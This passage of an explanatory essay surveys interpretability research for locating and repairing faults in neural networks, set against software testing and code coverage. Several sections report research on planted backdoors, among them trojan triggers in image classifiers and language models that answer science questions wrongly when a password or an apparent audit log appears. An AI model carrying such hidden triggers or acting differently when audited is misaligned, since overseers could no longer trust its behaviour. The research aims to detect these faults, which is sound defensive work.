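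To use patching on a failure, a researcher needs one input where the model fails and a closely matched input where it succeeds. For the Russian replies described earlier, these might be the vodka prompt and a version that the model answers in English. Spectrum-based localization has a similar requirement.

The computation required grows quickly with the length of the prompt and the number of layers. A ten-token sentence in a model with 28 layers has 280 vectors to restore, and each needs its own run from that layer onwards. An agent's prompt can contain thousands of tokens. Patching individual connections between components is slower still, because there are far more connections than components. Barez and colleagues compare several ways to do this. ACDC, an automated method, removes connections one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the behaviour nearly unchanged, so it needs many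 runs, and its result can depend on the order of removal. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many connections in parallel. It needs much less computation, but it assumes each change has a linear effect and can miss interactions between components.

These searches produce a circuit. To check it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, replacing those activations with stand-in values such as averages over other prompts. If the model still behaves the same way, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. If ablating the circuit itself destroys the behaviour, the circuit is necessary. Barez and colleagues report that small circuits seldom pass both tests, and that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

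### Circuits and the mistakes they leave out

Researchers usually choose a behaviour that the model performs well, then look for the circuit behind it. To locate a fault, however, they need to know what the model does when it goes wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing circuits explain this.

The main task was to complete sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. For example, the next word after "Katie and Vanessa go to the park, and Vanessa gives a bone to" should be "Katie". GPT-2 small, an early language model, chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts (0.9%).

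A circuit published in 2023 for this behaviour contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Attention heads are the components that copy information from one word's position to another. Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit and three others found by automated methods. They ran each circuit with average values in place of the rest of the model and measured how often it chose the same name as the full model.

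| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution patching (a refined version) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible, so whenever a circuit fails to reproduce one of the full model's errors, it gives the correct answer. The published circuit does this on about 85% of the prompts that the full model gets wrong. It still scores 0.956 on a standard measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's average preference for the correct name, where 1 is a perfect match. Because the model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts, a circuit can score well on this average while leaving almost all of the errors unexplained.

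The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight during the ACDC search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also studied larger models on science questions and arithmetic. Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 38% of the hard science questions used to find its circuit. Yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

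Some of the difference arises because models tend to make errors when two answers are almost tied, and a small disturbance can then change the outcome. To allow for this, the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama 3.1 on the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and only 46.7% of the close correct answers, so closeness accounted for the whole gap. In the task with the two names, a gap remained for every circuit after the same comparison.

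A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In another test, a four-layer model had to fill in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. One circuit found by an automated method matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for components missing from the published circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. They used gradients to pick promising ones, tested those exactly, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Simply biasing the original circuit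 towards the wrong name reproduced 20%, so the chosen heads did more than make errors more common.

The researchers could also trace the mechanism behind many of these errors. The model has some heads that copy a name into the answer and others that make the first group less likely to copy the giver's name. In many failures, information about the object, such as "bone", changed what the second group passed on, and the copying heads then copied the giver's name. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with information from the same sentence about a "snack", the circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. This is quite close to what a software engineer wants from localization, because it identifies a cause and predicts the effect of changing it.

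However, the search took place in a small model from 2019, on sentences built from 15 templates, and in a circuit that researchers had already studied for years. It also used known errors to choose the heads, so it could explain failures only after someone had collected examples of them.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried a range of these tools on a more realistic failure. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, tasks on live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a "Shop" link.

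The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list. Across 300 tasks, the model took 2,071 actions and hallucinated 32.6% of them. Many of the hallucinated actions were attempts to use a "Search" or "Find" element that fit the model's plan but did not exist on the site.

The researchers first disturbed one component at a time while the model was choosing valid actions. They added noise to individual attention heads and multiplied the outputs of individual feed-forward layers by ten. (A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, whereas attention moves information between tokens.) Some of these changes made the model invent an element, but the inventions were mostly unlike those in its natural failures. Amplifying layer 15 produced a garbled string of letters and zeros, whereas the natural failures were plausible labels such as "Search make, model,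 or keyword". Breaking a component can therefore cause a different failure from the one under investigation.

Next they tried to correct the hallucinations by tripling the output of selected heads and halving that of selected feed-forward layers. They also trained a probe to separate hallucinated from valid actions and shifted the model's activations along the direction the probe learned, a technique called steering.

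| Change to the model | Hallucinations corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in layer 22, feed-forward layers 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| All heads in layers 22 and 27, feed-forward layers 22–24 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Ten heads with the largest effects in the noise test, feed-forward layers 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85% | 7% |

Per 1,000 actions at the study's hallucination rate, the best change to components would correct about 29 and spoil about 16, while steering would correct about 277 and spoil about 47. The components that looked most important in the noise test were poor places to intervene, but steering along a direction found from labelled examples worked well.

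The probe could also predict a hallucination before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action higher than a randomly chosen valid one, so guessing would give 0.5. The decision was apparently well under way by the end of the prompt. But the probe became much less accurate, and steering much less effective, when Aghzal and colleagues changed the text format of the action list. The direction had captured something about the prompt's layout as well as the tendency to invent elements.

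Activation patching located the source of the failure only broadly. Corrupting the action list cut the probability of "Search" to 0.325, and restoring a vector at layer 27 recovered as much as 0.36. When the task description was corrupted instead, restoration recovered less than 0.02. The list clearly influences the failure, but these results don't identify which property of the list makes the model ignore it. A pretrained sparse autoencoder didn't help identify it either, since the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly concerned unrelated words.

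Long tasks also make matched pairs hard to find. A hallucinated action and a valid one usually come from different pages, at different stages of different tasks. The researchers tried to make pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, but the model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. After the first action that differed, the two runs were on different pages and no longer comparable.

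A few lines of ordinary code could catch this particular failure. A hallucinated action is by definition absent from the list, so the code could compare each choice with the list and reject any that do not match. Internal analysis is more useful where no such check exists, but there it would also lack the perfect labels that this study used to train its probe.

### Shared work and spare parts

The tax program computes its result in one place, and if an engineer deletes the faulty comparison, no other line takes over. A neural network can compute a result in more than one place, and when one part is removed, other parts can compensate.

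The circuit for the two names includes backup heads, which copy a name into the answer when researchers ablate the heads that normally do so. An experimenter who ablates a main head and sees little change could easily conclude that the head was unimportant. Ablating parts one at a time therefore tends to understate the importance of any part that has a substitute. The same problem can arise in a program with redundant components, but there the redundancy is usually documented.

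In about half of its valid steps, the web agent chose an element that it had used earlier in the task. When the researchers corrupted the action list on those steps, the agent could still recover the element's name from its record of past actions. On the other steps, the same corruption changed its choice. A map of which inputs matter, averaged over all steps, would describe neither group well.

Barez and colleagues write that it is hard to find circuits that are strictly necessary and sufficient, partly because networks have redundant pathways. They add that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases. This makes it harder to locate the source of failures, which are often unusual cases. In the two-name task, many of the errors came from small contributions that researchers had left out to keep the circuit simple.

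Researchers can reduce the problem by ablating several parts at once, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form more than 10,000 pairs and almost half a million groups of three, not counting feed-forward layers or positions in the sentence.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

In the tax program, one line contains the visible mistake, controls whether the result is wrong, and is the natural place to make the repair. In a network, these may be three separate places. A probe can read a property from one layer, patching a second layer may change the answer, and changing the weights of a third may be the best way to fix the failure.

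Hase and colleagues tested how well causal tracing predicts which layers are best to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer's feed-forward output contributed to the right answer. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights at one layer so that the model would give a new, false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They repeated this at nine layers. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

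Tracing results were a poor predictor of editing success. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

On average, ROME's edits achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last, so this comparison leaves little for localization to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other ways of changing the weights and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same situation as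 in causal tracing. They got similar results with another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts.

They attribute this to information building up gradually from layer to layer, which lets an edit at one layer override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, since it measures which activations carry a fact through the model, which is a different question from where best to change the weights. They also caution that results from short factual statements in models of up to six billion parameters may not apply to other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

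A successful repair at one place in a network is convincing evidence that the failure originates there only if equally careful repairs elsewhere do not work. Researchers often change a part they have identified, see the behaviour change and take this as proof that they found the right place. However, researchers have since found a case where the best possible edit at a randomly chosen place was as effective as one at the place localization had suggested.

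The same issue arises in unlearning, where developers try to remove unwanted content that a model has memorised. Many methods change only the region that seems to hold the content, to try to preserve everything else. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, considered the effectiveness of these methods uncertain because earlier evaluations had not thoroughly examined how well they balance removing the content with preserving the rest.

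Localization has been more useful in repairing image classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) examines eight methods that adjust individual neurons, typically by ranking neurons or weights and then searching for better values for the most suspicious ones. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearer tests of whether the ranking matters.

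RepTran repairs errors in a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kinds of layers as a language model. The experiments covered 18 types of error, such as mistaking one class for another, with 14 to 56 misclassified images for each. RepTran gives each weight in a feed-forward layer a score based on how strongly the weight influences the output, how much changing it would affect the wrong answers, and whether the neuron it connects to behaves differently on misclassified images. An evolutionary search then tries many new values for the top-scoring weights and keeps those that correct errors without disturbing correct answers.

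RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of the errors of the targeted type, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, an earlier method. For all 18 error types, RepTran did significantly better than the same kind of search on randomly chosen weights. It also beat a version of Arachne that could select as many weights as RepTran did, so the advantage did not come merely from changing more of the network. The test data contained only 8 to 42 errors of each type.

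This contradicts Hase and colleagues less than it may seem. Causal tracing looks for activations that carry a fact, while RepTran partly looks for good places to make a repair, since its score includes a direct estimate of how much changing a weight would affect the errors. Its success shows that such places can be found and that they are better than random ones, but the original fault may still be elsewhere or spread over the whole network.

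Ishimoto and colleagues also describe a competing method, PRoViT, that doesn't try to locate the fault. It always changes the final layer, wherever the fault began, and can guarantee correct answers on the images supplied for the repair. A programmer could do something similar by adding a line at the end of the tax program that grants the allowance to anyone with an income of exactly 50,000, which would correct the output but leave the faulty comparison in place.

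Some localization methods also need information that a developer is unlikely to have. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a network. To find the neurons responsible, the method runs a triggered image through both the faulty network and a clean one, then ranks neurons by how much their contributions to the output differ. A developer who already had a clean copy of the network could use it instead of repairing the faulty one. The method outperformed the best existing one by up to 10.56%, usually losing less than 2% in ordinary accuracy.

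## Turning an internal finding into an input that fails

DeepFault's altered images look almost the same as the originals, so a tester can't tell from a failure on one of them which real photographs might also cause failures. A finding about a kind of input, such as "photographs that contain a fork", would be more useful because testers could collect or make examples themselves.

Getting from an internal finding to inputs like these takes five steps:

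1. Look inside the network for a suspect association, such as a feature that supports one class but also responds to an unrelated object.
2. Write down which inputs should fail because of it, and what the wrong output should be.
3. Build those inputs.
4. Run the model on them and count the failures.
5. Do the same with a control set that lacks the suspect feature but is otherwise as similar as possible.

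The written prediction makes the finding falsifiable, which Lee and colleagues require of any claim about a fault. The control set is necessary because almost any change to an input causes some failures. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs fail when a tester pastes in the suspect object, but 35 fail when the tester pastes in a different one. The association explains only about five of the 40 failures.

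### A whale, a baseball and a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) worked through these steps with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to each part of a photograph, so every part has its own activation vector. The researchers took one vector at random from each of a million photographs and arranged the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly the average activations. Together, these pictures form an activation atlas, with fur in one region, water in another and printed text in a third.

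They also estimated how much each cell supports a given class:

support(h, c) = h · ∇ₕ logit_c

Here h is an activation vector, logit_c is the network's raw score for class c, and the gradient ∇ₕ gives how fast that score changes as each activation increases.

The researchers compared two classes by sorting the cells by how much more each cell supported one class than the other. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. In a later layer, the same detector supported various kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". The network seemed to be using one detector for two unrelated things.

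If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball", which is arguably correct.

The atlas also gave some indication of how strong an effect to expect. Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison between woks and frying pans, but close to the middle, which suggested a weaker effect. Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan did have a weaker effect than the baseball had.

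Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs. About two in five photographs were reclassified as the class the researchers had predicted, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also pasted in random noise as a control to check that the patches weren't simply hiding the original object. Noise is a fairly weak control because it doesn't resemble anything. Pasting in ordinary objects that the atlas had not singled out would have better tested whether the atlas picked the right ones.

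The researchers note that many pairs of classes yield no such patch, that they tested only one network, and that patches computed directly from gradients fool networks far more reliably. They credit the atlas with revealing this kind of failure before they knew to look for it. But an atlas shows only activations that occurred in the sampled photographs, not how features combine, so a person still had to think of putting a baseball next to a whale.

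### Writing a neuron's behaviour as a rule

Reading an atlas depends on a researcher noticing that a picture looks like two things at once. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step. They studied a network that recognises scenes, using photographs in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours. For each of 512 neurons, a search combined the labels with AND, OR and NOT, and looked for the rule that best matched the image regions where the neuron was most active. It scored each rule as follows:

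IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the rule is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

Mu and Andreas found a neuron in an image classifier that followed the rule "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" and strongly supported the class "swimming hole". Turning the water blue should therefore weaken that answer. When they did this to a photograph of a swimming hole, the network answered "grotto". Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into an image of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

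Mu and Andreas tried the same images on three other networks trained on the same data. Many of the networks misclassified the blue water image, but only the original misclassified the igloo image. They infer that the water error comes from a bias in the data and the igloo error from a quirk of one model. This comparison could help a developer decide whether to repair the data or the weights.

The method also worked on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron fired on the word "nobody" and pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" followed from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the model called it a contradiction.

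These cases are hand-picked, without an overall success rate. The rules also describe the neurons only roughly. Even with up to ten labels per rule, the average IoU was 0.099, so a typical rule and its neuron overlap on about a tenth of the area they cover together. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) add in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the rules are based only on a neuron's highest activations. An object that activates a neuron moderately could cause a failure without appearing in the neuron's rule.

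### Looking for planted triggers

Neither of these projects could report a hit rate. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting twelve trojans, also called backdoors, in an ImageNet classifier. To do this, they altered or relabelled a small share of the images and trained the network a little further, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

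| Type of trigger | Triggers and wrong answers | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| A patch on the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole image | Jaguar → vizsla (a dog); elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
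| An object in the scene | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → mobile phone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

They compared nine tools that generate or select images to show what might trigger a given wrong answer. Some of the tools adjust a patch until the network gives that answer. "Robust feature-level adversaries" do this through an image generator, so the patches look more like real objects. Feature visualization creates an image that strongly activates one neuron, either the output neuron for the wrong class or an inner neuron that supports it. SNAFUE starts with artificial patches and searches about 265,000 natural pictures for ones that produce similar activations.

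For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best were two versions of the feature-level adversaries, SNAFUE, and one form of feature visualization. People could recognise some of the patch and object triggers, but no tool helped them identify the style triggers. Combining the images from all nine tools gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant margin.

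Pictures of inner neurons helped people less than pictures of the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network detects a trigger through several neurons together, and that many inner neurons respond to things unrelated to the trojan. This fits poorly with the five-step procedure, because most of the best tools worked without identifying a suspect feature. They needed access to the network to compute gradients, but they worked back from the output to the input. SNAFUE is a partial exception, since it compares activations.

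The researchers also specified which wrong answer the tools should aim for, help that a real tester would lack. A tester who had never heard of the fork trojan would have to run the search for all 1,000 classes and notice that forks are an odd thing to find under "cicada".

Casper and colleagues write that there are "comparatively few cases" in which interpretability tools have identified previously unknown bugs. They think this is partly because many tools analyse a model only on data the user already has. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image responsible for an answer, using images that contained a trojan's trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Real bugs may be even harder to find than trojans, because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations.

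SNAFUE did find some unplanted weaknesses. Casper and colleagues ran it on a smaller ImageNet network, pairing each class with the five classes the network most easily confused it with. They found, for example, that adding a cat makes the network misclassify an envelope as a carton, and that adding a young child makes it misclassify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. SNAFUE also found natural patches that caused the same misclassifications as each of the nine successful ImageNet examples that earlier researchers had designed by hand, including three from Carter and colleagues.

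Of the 50,000 patches in the main search, 6.9% succeeded at least half the time. In a control experiment, the researchers cut patches from photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those succeeded. The control results are less interesting despite the higher success rate, because a network that labels a bicycle "tricycle" when a piece of tricycle is pasted on it has hardly made a mistake. SNAFUE excluded pictures that the network associated closely with the target class, so its successful patches are more likely to reveal real failures. It was much less effective between unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

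### Four secret triggers

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited other researchers to do better on the same network. With the best earlier tool, people had identified the trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who failed to recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. Yun and colleagues set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches.

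The network also contained four secret trojans, and entrants could use any means to find them. Entrants had to name each trigger without a list of options, which is harder than the survey task.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Found | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Found | Found | Found | "Christmas tree" |
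| Moore and colleagues | Found | "Basket" | Found | Found |
| Nicolson | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Yun and colleagues | Found | Found | Found | Found |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. In some of the wrong ones, the tools may have found associations that the network had learned correctly, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Tagade and Rumbelow describe this problem with their own method, in which the strong, legitimate features of a class tend to hide the planted one.

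Nicolson and Yun's team both dealt with it by comparing the network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, turns a word into a direction in the network's activation space and measures how strongly each class responds to that direction. If the altered network is sensitive to a word and the clean one is not, the word is probably connected with the trojan. Requiring a clean network is fairly realistic, since a developer who has just fine-tuned a model usually still has the previous version. Comparing the two could reveal faults that fine-tuning introduced, but would miss faults that were already there.

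### The same number of images, with and without neuron analysis

To find out whether internal analysis is worth the effort, a tester should compare it with a simpler method given the same number of attempts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) comes close to making this comparison. CLIP is a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. It classifies an image by choosing the class name whose vector is most similar to the image's.

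The researchers traced each neuron's contribution through the later attention heads to the output. They found that this contribution always points in roughly the same direction, which they could describe with a short list of words. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Such overlaps suggest which objects the model might confuse with each other.

To make the model mistake a dog for a deer, for example, they took v, the difference between the vectors for "deer" and "dog", and selected the 100 neurons most closely aligned with it. They then scored every word j in a list of 30,000:

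score(j) = Σₙ γⱼₙ (v · rₙ)

Here rₙ is the direction of neuron n, and γⱼₙ is the weight of word j in that neuron's description. A word scores high when it is prominent in the descriptions of neurons that help separate the two classes. A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with high-scoring words but left out deer, and an image generator produced 100 pictures from them. The researchers repeated this three times and removed pictures that lacked a dog or contained a deer.

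They made the same number of pictures using three simpler sources of words. The first used random neurons. The second described neurons by how ablating them changes the output, which can miss a neuron's role because other neurons compensate. The third used no neurons, only the words whose vectors were closest to v. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that the model misclassified when it had to choose between the two classes.

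| Object shown → wrong answer | Neuron analysis | Similar words | Ablation | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Neuron analysis did best on all five tasks, although the results for birds and frogs varied enough between repetitions that the difference there may be due to chance. Across the tasks, it averaged 9.7 failures per 100 pictures, compared with 2.1 for similar words. At those rates, a tester using similar words would need about 460 pictures to find as many failures as neuron analysis does with 100. The analysis is therefore worthwhile if it takes less work than making and checking another 360 pictures. The neuron descriptions can also be reused for other pairs of classes.

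A good black-box tester would be a stronger baseline than a fixed list of similar words, because they could notice which pictures fooled the model and make more like them. The comparison shows that the neurons contain useful information beyond the class names, but not that a tester needs it to find these failures.

### Why the same approach is harder with text

An algorithm can make a pixel 1% brighter and check whether a neuron's activation rises, but it can't change a word by 1%, because text is made of discrete tokens. A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Gradients show how to change an embedding to activate a chosen feature more strongly, but the best embedding usually lies between those of real tokens. Replacing it with the nearest real token can lose much of the activation.

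Trying every possible prompt is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ prompts of only twelve tokens, almost all of them nonsense. Text is also harder to alter at random than images are, since swapping a random word into a sentence usually ruins it, while a photograph with a baseball pasted into it is still a photograph.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use gradients only as hints. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), starts with a few random prompts. The gradients suggest tokens that might increase the activation, and the algorithm tries many single-token swaps, runs the model on each new prompt and keeps the best ones. It scores a prompt t by

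score(t) = f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen feature. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it, so ordinary sentences have low surprise and gibberish has high surprise. The weight λ determines how much fluency matters. EPO keeps the best prompt for each of several values of λ, and a researcher can then choose between a strange prompt with a high activation and a more natural one with a lower activation.

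One neuron in the language model Pythia 12B responded to "for example" and "i.e.". Prompts generated with EPO showed that it also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and that it responded even more strongly to combined phrases such as "i.e. for example". Someone searching ordinary text would need a very large collection to find the misspelling.

However, the search is unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that no such prompt exists. Favoring fluent prompts can also make a search less successful. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a related task, searching for prompts that have the same effect on a model as a given original. The prompts found were often unintelligible, and adding a fluency penalty made their effect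 match the original's less well.

### From an active feature to a failing prompt

Sparse autoencoder features are good targets for these searches. For the "Russia" feature in Claude, a tester could search for natural English prompts that activate it without mentioning anything Russian. The control set would be equally natural prompts that don't activate the feature.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods can find such prompts. It compared EPO, two improved versions of EPO, and GPT-4o on 205 features from two open language models. GPT-4o had no access to the models' internals, but it was given a description of each feature and the texts that activated it most. Among reasonably fluent prompts, EPO reached a higher activation than GPT-4o for 97% of the features, and a higher activation than the strongest examples from a large body of text for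 95%.

This was partly because some of the descriptions were wrong. One feature fired mostly on the number "1", but its description led GPT-4o to write about something else. EPO doesn't use the descriptions, so its results can help correct them. Test prompts written from a feature's label alone may not activate the feature.

A prompt can produce a high activation without making the model fail, though. Few studies of language models give feature-guided and black-box methods the same budget and count the failures each finds. *ContextBench* compares each method's strongest prompts rather than their results for the same amount of computation. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably write better prompts.

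GPT-4o did best when the task was to change the model's output by rewriting one sentence of a short story so that the model would predict a different word later. One story ended with experts finding a politician's healthcare plan either "sound" or "rash". EPO made "rash" more likely by inserting a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which suggested a skin rash. The prediction changed as intended, but a tester would learn little from this about how the model judges healthcare plans.

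Graham and colleagues also tested whether EPO could recover the triggers of planted behaviours when given only the unwanted output. Some of the models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for an older search that ignores fluency. Neither method found a password of two or three tokens, because part of a password has no effect and changing one token at a time therefore gives the search nothing to improve on. The researchers report no black-box success rate for this task.

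Another model gave wrong answers when the prompt contained a log suggesting that someone was auditing it. EPO never produced a prompt that resembled these logs. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise the trigger from the model's activations, and used EPO to search for prompts that activated the probe's direction. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and almost always produced wrong answers. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, and a tester who already had those would not need to search for it.

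*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a procedure that works partly in the opposite direction. It first identifies the circuit for a task, then uses gradients to generate inputs on which the model fails, and finally uses those inputs to find the vulnerable components. An ordinary search for bad outputs finds the failures, and the internal analysis helps to explain them.

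## Coverage as a measure of how much has been tested

A search that starts from a suspect feature only tests what someone already suspects. Testers also need to know which parts of a system they haven't tested yet. Programmers use coverage to find this out.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of the program's possible decision outcomes that the tests produce. Suppose a program adds a supplement for people over 65 and does nothing extra for anyone else. A single test with a 70-year-old runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the test produces only one of the decision's two outcomes, so branch coverage is 50% until someone adds a test with a younger person.

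Modified condition coverage is stricter. It requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision that combines n conditions, so "over 65 and resident in the country" needs four. US aviation rules require a similar measure, MC/DC, for the most critical aircraft software.

Full coverage doesn't mean a program is correct. In the tax program with the faulty comparison, tests with incomes of 40,000 and 60,000 run every statement and produce both outcomes of the check. Both pass, but the program gives the wrong result at exactly 50,000. Low coverage is more informative, because tests can't find a bug in a line they never run.

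### Whether coverage predicts fault finding

Many companies treat high coverage as a sign of good testing. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because a suite of 1,000 tests usually covers more code and finds more bugs than a suite of ten. Coverage and the number of bugs found would therefore rise together even if the number of bugs found depended only on the number of tests.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size. They built 31,000 test suites from random subsets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites of three tests, 1,000 of ten, 1,000 of 30 and so on. To measure how well each suite found faults, they generated thousands of altered copies of each program, called mutants, and counted how many the suite detected.

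When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of test suites, they found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and the share of mutants detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. Branch and modified condition coverage predicted fault finding no better than simple statement coverage. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

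In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the complete test suites of 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage was strongly correlated with mutant detection. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not make it more accurate.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that researchers should not treat test suite size as a confounder or hold it fixed. Adding a test can never reduce coverage or the number of faults detected, and earlier work had found that small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage hardly exist in practice. Programmers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so comparing only suites of equal size leaves out much of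 what happens when a team tries to improve coverage.

The random subsets also differ from the suites a programmer would build from a coverage report. Chen and colleagues imitated that process on 231 real Java faults, adding a test only if it covered something the earlier tests had not. The chance of detecting the fault rose with coverage, but the number of tests rose too. This result alone does not show whether adding the same number of tests at random would have worked as well.

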